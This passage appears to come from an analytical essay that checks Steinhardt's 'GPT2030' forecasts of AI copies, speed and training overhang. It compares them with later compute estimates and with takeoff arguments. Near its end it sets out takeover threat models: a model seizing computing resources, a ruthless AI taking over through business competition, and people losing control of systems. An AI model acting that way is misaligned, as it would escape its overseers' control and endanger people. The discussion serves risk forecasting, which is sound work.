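| GPT-3's training compute, divided by the cost of one pass | 3.1 × 10²³ / 3.5 × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10¹¹ passes | 3,400 |
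| Growth in compute to 2030, under Chinchilla scaling | × √33,000, or about 180 | 620,000 |
| Correction for GPT-3's size | × 4 | 2.5 million |
| Allowance for limited data | 100-fold growth instead of 180-fold | 1.4 million |
| Steinhardt's final figure | | 1.8 million |

The factor of 4 is there because OpenAI had made GPT-3 about four times too large for its training budget, so a model of the right size would have needed a quarter of the compute to run. The result of 2.5 million is about right. A common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work, 20 training tokens per weight, gives 2.1 million for a training run of 10²⁸ FLOPs.

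The next step depends more on judgment. The model from Villalobos and colleagues implied that datasets would grow only 8-fold by 2030 if developers could use only high-quality text. Steinhardt thought this too pessimistic, since developers would find a way to use lower-quality or synthetic data. Synthetic data could also increase the overhang. In one method, a model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and Steinhardt assumed that training would use about five of them. Because of the discarded attempts, each token of training takes 2.8 times as much compute. With a fixed compute budget, the best model is then smaller and takes less compute to run, which would raise the growth from 180-fold to 300-fold. He settled on a central estimate of 100-fold.

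However, multiplying 3,400 by 100 and by 4 gives 1.36 million, not 1.8 million. Reaching his figure takes 132-fold growth rather than 100-fold. The discrepancy is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million. Holden Karnofsky, following work by Ajeya Cotra, had estimated a much higher number. He calculated that the compute used for a training run of 10³⁰ FLOPs could run 100 million copies of a human-level model for a year. Steinhardt's square-root scaling would give about 18 million for a training run of that size.

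### An amount of work and the time it takes

The 1.8 million years are an amount of work, and how soon GPT2030 could finish it depends on how many chips it runs on. Steinhardt assumed that the training run would last at most 1.2 years. If it lasted that long, the same chips could then run 1.5 million copies at human speed, which would take another 1.2 years to do 1.8 million years of work. Making each copy five times faster would not shorten this time, because the chips could then run only 300,000 copies.

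Yet Steinhardt wrote that the work would take 2.4 months. Hadshar's *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* takes him to mean 1.8 million copies, each working at five times human speed, which would finish in a fifth of a year, or 2.4 months. But those copies would do 9 million years of work a year, six times what the training chips can supply. The 2.4-month figure is right only if training itself took 2.4 months or the owner has six times as many chips. The corrected count of 14,400 very fast agents also depends on one of these conditions. After a 1.2-year training run, the training chips alone could run 2,400.

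Having six times as many chips is plausible. Steinhardt thought an owner with a strong reason might run ten times as many copies by using chips beyond those used for training, and AI companies have since installed large numbers of chips to serve users.

### The count today

Training compute would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year to get from GPT-3's level to 10²⁸ FLOPs in ten years. Public estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶, about nine times what that path implies. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, of which about 44% served users. If the rest trained a single model for 1.2 years at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, close to the forecast. No company is likely to devote all its research chips to one model for that long, but Steinhardt's compute forecast for 2030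 looks reachable and may prove low.

To work out how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, Epoch AI estimated the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, in two ways. Dividing the computing power available for users by the amount the model used per token gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Counting about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, and adding a quarter for business customers gave 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

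Epoch AI also converted tokens into workers in two ways. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which makes GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a job that takes a person an hour, which makes it equal to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined these into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model can do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

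If a person is counted as working round the clock, as Steinhardt does, 19 trillion tokens a day is the output of 26 million people. That is 17 times the 1.5 million copies he expected GPT2030's training chips to run. He also checked the 1.5 million figure against demand. ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023 were requesting perhaps 50,000 person-days of text a day, and he thought 20-fold growth, to a million, was fairly plausible. By Epoch AI's estimate, demand for text had grown about 500-fold by the fall of 2025.

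The main reason is that models have stayed much smaller than he projected. His figures imply that GPT2030 would need about 21 trillion FLOPs for each token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion, 35 to 210 times less. Chinchilla scaling minimizes training compute, but as Erdil notes, companies now spend as much on running models as on training them, or more. It therefore makes sense to train a small model on far more data than Chinchilla scaling recommends. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. This took little more than twice GPT-3's compute, and the model's training overhang is about 170,000 years, 50 times GPT-3's. Many developers also use sparse models, which activate only some of their weights for each token, so a large model can still take little compute to run.

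Long reasoning, by contrast, lowers the count. Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that if models reach human-level performance through heavy use of inference, the same chips will yield fewer human equivalents. Epoch AI's numbers allow a rough estimate of the reduction. Steinhardt equates an hour of human thought with 30,000 tokens, and GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times that many on an hour-long task. If a run of 10²⁸ FLOPs produced a model that needed as little compute per token as GPT-5, the training overhang would be 63 to 380 million years by Steinhardt's method. Allowing for the extra tokens reduces it to between 2 and 114 million, so his 1.8 million is just below the bottom of the range.

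The extra tokens also take time. At 42 tokens a second, which Steinhardt called five times human speed, a model that writes 100,000 tokens one after another needs 40 minutes for a task that takes a person an hour. If it writes a million, it needs almost seven hours.

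## What the numbers were used to argue about takeoff and risk

Steinhardt argued that a workforce as large and fast as GPT2030 would speed up some kinds of research and make cyberattacks and manipulation easier. Other writers soon used similar counts to argue that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, might last a year or less.

### Which research would speed up

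Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to help most with work that suits its skills and needs little data from slow or costly experiments. The work should also split into parts the model can do reliably, or have results that are easy to check. Mathematics fits well because it takes only thinking and writing, and mathematicians can tell when someone has proved a theorem.

Steinhardt counted only about 3,000 mathematicians in the United States, so he thought GPT2030 could produce ten times their annual output every few days. Even the smaller workforce that the training chips could support, 1.5 million copies at human speed, would supply enough hours. At 2,000 hours a year each, 3,000 people work 6 million hours, which the copies would match in four hours. Equal hours may not mean equal output, though, because many proofs build on earlier ones and have to come after them.

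Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to do only part of the work of machine-learning research. It would write the code, run the experiments and draft the results, while people chose the experiments and judged write-ups that might be unreliable. A graduate student in 2030 might then have the resources that a professor with several strong students had in 2023. He also expected gains in the parts of social science where most of the labor is finding and labeling data.

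To make the total easier to picture, Rose Hadshar calculated that it would take about 40 million people, each working 2,000 hours a year, to do 1.8 million human-equivalent years of work in 2.4 months. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and Germany's whole labor force is about 44 million. But finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips as a 1.2-year training run. On the training chips alone, GPT2030 would match about 6.6 million people, still some 20 times Hadshar's figure for the work of all the world's AI researchers.

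### AI research inside the companies

*Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), summarizes figures OpenAI published on how its own researchers use AI agents. In late March 2026, the median researcher used $14 worth of AI a day. By mid-August the figure was over $600, and agents logged 3.1 workdays for every eight-hour day of human work. The typical researcher ran four agents at once. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help, and OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as these measures.

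This is close to the division of labor that Steinhardt predicted for 2030. The researchers probably use only a few agents each because people can direct and check only so much work at once. A shortage of copies is probably not the reason, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of millions of digital workers in 2025.

Models have improved quickly on tests of particular research skills. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, collects several results from public sources. In one Anthropic test, a model has to make the training code for a small language model run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

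Models did worse on PostTrainBench, which asks them to improve small open models through further training. The best agents scored 25 to 28%, while versions of those models tuned by researchers at leading companies scored 51%. Anthropic also had a team of agents work on a safety problem after a researcher gave them a direction. The agents beat the company's baseline, but only at small scale, and their methods did not yet carry over to a production model.

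Clark concluded from this evidence that AI could automate much, and perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development. He was less sure that it could automate the research itself. He still gave a 60% or higher chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. His main reason was that most progress comes from scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes more persistence than brilliance.

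### Would GPT2030 arrive before 2030?

One commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that if GPT2030 would greatly accelerate AI research, a model from 2027 should already accelerate it substantially. GPT2030's abilities would then arrive before 2030.

If the trends point to the abilities arriving in mid-2030, but AI doubles the pace of research from the start of 2027, the remaining three and a half years of progress would take 21 months, and the abilities would arrive around October 2028. The doubling includes only new help from AI, because the trends already reflect any help it gave researchers in the past.

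The objection is sound, and Steinhardt's projection didn't explicitly account for this feedback. But the feedback probably doesn't explain why some abilities have already come early. Models reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025, and eight months later OpenAI's median researcher was still using only $14 worth of AI a day. If research by agents does bring the date forward, most of the effect should appear from 2026 onward.

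### From copies to an intelligence explosion

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He assumed that by 2027 tens of millions of A100-equivalent chips would be available to run models, at about $1 an hour each. At GPT-4 Turbo's price of $0.03 per thousand tokens, that budget buys about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, so this would match the output of nearly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments left 100 million automated researchers. Using Steinhardt's figure of 500 tokens a minute instead would give 20 million.

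Aschenbrenner then cited Steinhardt's rule for trading copies for speed. He wrote that the owner could go from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times by running "only" 1 million researchers. A million researchers at 100 times human speed do as much work as 100 million at human speed, so by his figures the change would not reduce total output. Under the rule, however, output should fall to between a fifth and a quarter of its previous level.

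Steinhardt seems to have counted the initial speed twice. Dividing 100 million by 125, the rule's reduction in copies for k = 5, gives 800,000, or roughly his million. That would be correct if he had started with 100 million copies, each running at 5 times human speed. But his 100 million were human equivalents, which 20 million copies would supply at that speed. The rule leaves about 220,000 copies at 100 times human speed. His 2.4-month figure has a similar problem.

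The speeds also depend on the unit. Aschenbrenner took his starting speed from GPT-4 at its release, when it ran at about Steinhardt's human speed. The "100 times human speed" in his essay is about 167 tokens a second, or 20 times human speed by Steinhardt's measure.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a similar estimate for the *AI 2027* scenario. The table puts the three forecasts into Steinhardt's unit.

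| Forecast | Workforce as stated | Human equivalents at 500 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, GPT2030 on its training chips | 1.5 million copies at human speed | 1.5 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | 100 million people at 100 tokens a minute | 20 million |
| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second | 8 million |
| Dean, late 2027 | 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second | 31 million |

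Dean's own summary gives a larger figure for the end of 2027, a million copies at 50 times human speed.

Dean gets more workers than Steinhardt, three years sooner, by adding several premises. The leading company uses 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power and designs its own chips for running models. During 2027 it shrinks its best model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while making it far more capable. Dean acknowledged that this part of the forecast depends heavily on the scenario's rapid progress. In the scenario, AI also multiplies the pace of research by 4 in early 2027 and by 2,000 at the end of the year, a far larger change than the fourfold growth in the workforce.

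In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) started, like Steinhardt, from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. They expected that within a few years the chips used for training could run many millions of copies. But they cautioned that the first models able to automate all AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expected efficiency gains to remove this limit soon afterward.

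Their argument also assumes that AI can automate all of AI research, and it depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. They measured this with r, the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Being able to run twice as many copies on the same chips counts as one doubling.

In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the number of researchers the chips can run. If the next doubling takes three papers (r above 1), the two researchers finish in six weeks. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinite progress after eight months. If the next doubling takes six papers (r below 1), the two researchers need three months, and progress keeps slowing.

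Eth and Davidson judged from past data that r is probably above 1. A lower value could still bring rapid change for a while. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months before slowing down. A larger workforce makes the first doubling faster, but we cannot infer r from its size.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips, so many of them might be left waiting. Dean's forecast accounts for this. In it, the company uses 35% of its computing power for experiments by late 2027 and only 6% to run the automated researchers, because adding more researchers would leave less for the experiments they need.

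Aschenbrenner called this the most important bottleneck, but argued that automated researchers could use the same chips at least ten times as effectively. They could test ideas on small models and extrapolate. He projected that a training cluster could run 100,000 experiments on the scale of GPT-4 in a year. They could also check code thoroughly before running it. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments better would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He also expected models trained on the results of millions of experiments to develop excellent intuition about which ones would work.

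Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised the counterexample that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute less to the leading models than perhaps a thousand people inside the companies. Bradbury thought this was because academics lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answered that many of them work on other topics and don't know what the companies have learned. He added that Google DeepMind was rumored to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but did not seem to be far ahead in algorithms.

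Aschenbrenner claimed only a tenfold acceleration from roughly a million times as much research effort, so his argument hardly changes if there are 20 million researchers instead of 100 million. How well they choose experiments matters more. Models were weak at this kind of judgment on Epoch AI's office tasks in 2026, and the tenfold gain remains a guess until models show that they can choose experiments well.

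### Learning in parallel

Copies of GPT2030 could also learn together, an idea Steinhardt credited to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Each copy would calculate how its weights should change based on its latest experience, and a central server would average these changes and apply the result to every copy. A million copies learning at human speed for a day would gain a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded down to 2,500.

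Averaging has diminishing returns. A change calculated from one example is a noisy guess at the best direction, and a larger batch of examples reduces the noise. Once little noise remains, more examples add almost nothing. In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues described this with a quantity called the gradient noise scale:

progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

A batch one tenth the size of the noise scale achieves 9% of the maximum progress, a batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50%, and a batch ten times the noise scale achieves 91%. Returns start to fall off sharply at the critical batch size. Developers already train models on batches in the millions, so Steinhardt expected that a million copies could learn in parallel with little waste.

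The supply of chips is a tighter limit. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so chips that can run 1.5 million copies can train only about 500,000 at the same speed. Those copies would do 1,400 years of learning a day. Reaching 2,500 years a day would take nearly twice as many chips, well within the tenfold expansion Steinhardt thought possible.

A commenter doubted that these were human-equivalent years. The figure is better read as an amount of experience than of education. A person who studies for 2,500 years can look for gaps in their knowledge, follow a question for decades and connect one subject with another, while a model that learns from users' questions does none of this. Users also tend to ask for things they expect the model to do well, so it gets little practice where it is weak.

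Developers have generally kept a chatbot's weights fixed after release, saving any lessons from its conversations for a later version. Parallel learning of this kind does happen before release, during reinforcement learning, when many copies practice at once on problems that developers choose and share the updates.

Steinhardt's warning about manipulation depends on the model learning from its users. A model that talks with a million people at once gets a million hours of conversation, or 114 years, in a single hour. Con artists become skilled after practicing on hundreds of people, and GPT2030 could practice on millions. But a chatbot, unlike a con artist, usually doesn't find out whether it succeeded, such as whether a user changed their vote or bought the product, unless its owner collects that information and trains on it. An advertiser or a political campaign would have good reason to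 do so. The danger therefore depends on what owners reward as well as how many people the model talks to.

### Hacking

Steinhardt expected hacking skill to grow with coding skill. A model can search large codebases more persistently than a person, and it is easy to check whether an attack has worked. The model could also practice on open-source programs without accessing anyone else's system. He concluded that GPT2030 could attack many targets quickly and in parallel.

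Steinhardt's original evidence included a link about ChatGPT and malware that changes its own code to avoid detection. One commenter, who had written such malware as a university project, replied that it was not very advanced. Another pointed out that the linked article described a design for malware that would call on ChatGPT, not a difficult program written by ChatGPT. Steinhardt removed the link. The general forecast did not depend on it, and models later beat forecasters' expectations on the hacking test Cybench.

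Commenters disagreed more about who would benefit. One argued that defenders would, since they could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. If a defender spends 10 hours securing a system and an attacker spends 100 looking for a way in, the attacker may succeed. If the defender spends 1,000 hours and the attacker 100,000, the attacker's chances are much worse, even though the attacker's advantage in hours grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. This assumes that a system has a limited number of flaws and that careful work can remove nearly all of them. In the best case, the defender can prove mathematically that the software behaves as intended.

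Another commenter replied that many owners never install fixes. A survey of 127 home routers had found that 46 had received no security update in the previous year. Research from 2015 found that, on average over four years, 87% of Android devices were open to attack by malicious apps. Manufacturers often have no reason to update old products, and sometimes nobody can update them because the source code is missing.

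Both arguments can hold for different systems. A company that runs its own software can repair a flaw the day it learns of it, while a forgotten router may stay vulnerable until someone throws it away. The order of events also matters. One participant suggested that AI might first help unskilled attackers and only later become a routine tool for finding and fixing flaws. Others proposed giving defenders access to new models first, much as security researchers already warn a company before they publish a flaw in its products. Even if software had no flaws, attackers could still deceive the people who control it.

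### Misalignment and the four scenarios

The 2023 post covered deliberate misuse but left out misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A commenter called this a conspicuous omission. The commenter argued that GPT2030 would understand its own situation and, with the right software around it, would act on goals, so Steinhardt should explain why it would not become a powerful adversary.

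Steinhardt turned to this risk in a sequel in November 2023. He imagined a system called GPT2030++, which has GPT2030's abilities plus human-level planning, decision-making and understanding of the world. His median date for such a system was 2035, five years later than for GPT2030. He then described four ways it could lead to catastrophe:

- A model with a drive to gather information starts seizing computing resources.
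- Business competition rewards ruthless AI systems until one of them takes over.
- A government's cyberattack spreads beyond its target and disables the world's digital infrastructure.
- Terrorists use a stolen biology model to develop a deadly virus.

For each scenario, he gave a probability between 3% and 20% that "something like it" was possible. This differs from the probability that it will happen, which also depends on whether a system as capable as GPT2030++ attempts something of the kind and succeeds.

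Expert advice made Steinhardt more doubtful about the hacking and biology scenarios. Two biologists leaned toward thinking the virus scenario was infeasible as written, partly because the virus's makers could not test successive versions on people. They thought other routes to a severe pandemic were more feasible. A security researcher was very unsure how many computers an attack could take over.

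Systems engineers told Steinhardt that a large model spread across hijacked consumer machines would run about 1,000 times less efficiently than on specialized chips. One thought it might need a second or more for each token. That is at most 60 tokens a minute, about an eighth of Steinhardt's estimate of human thinking speed, whereas GPT2030++ was supposed to be five times as fast as a person. The engineers thought smaller data centers were a more plausible target.

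Steinhardt ranked the competition and cyberattack scenarios as the most plausible, followed by the information-gathering model and then the virus. In both leading scenarios, people push a system toward harmful behavior and then lose control of it. He concluded that preventing only misuse or only misalignment would probably not be enough.
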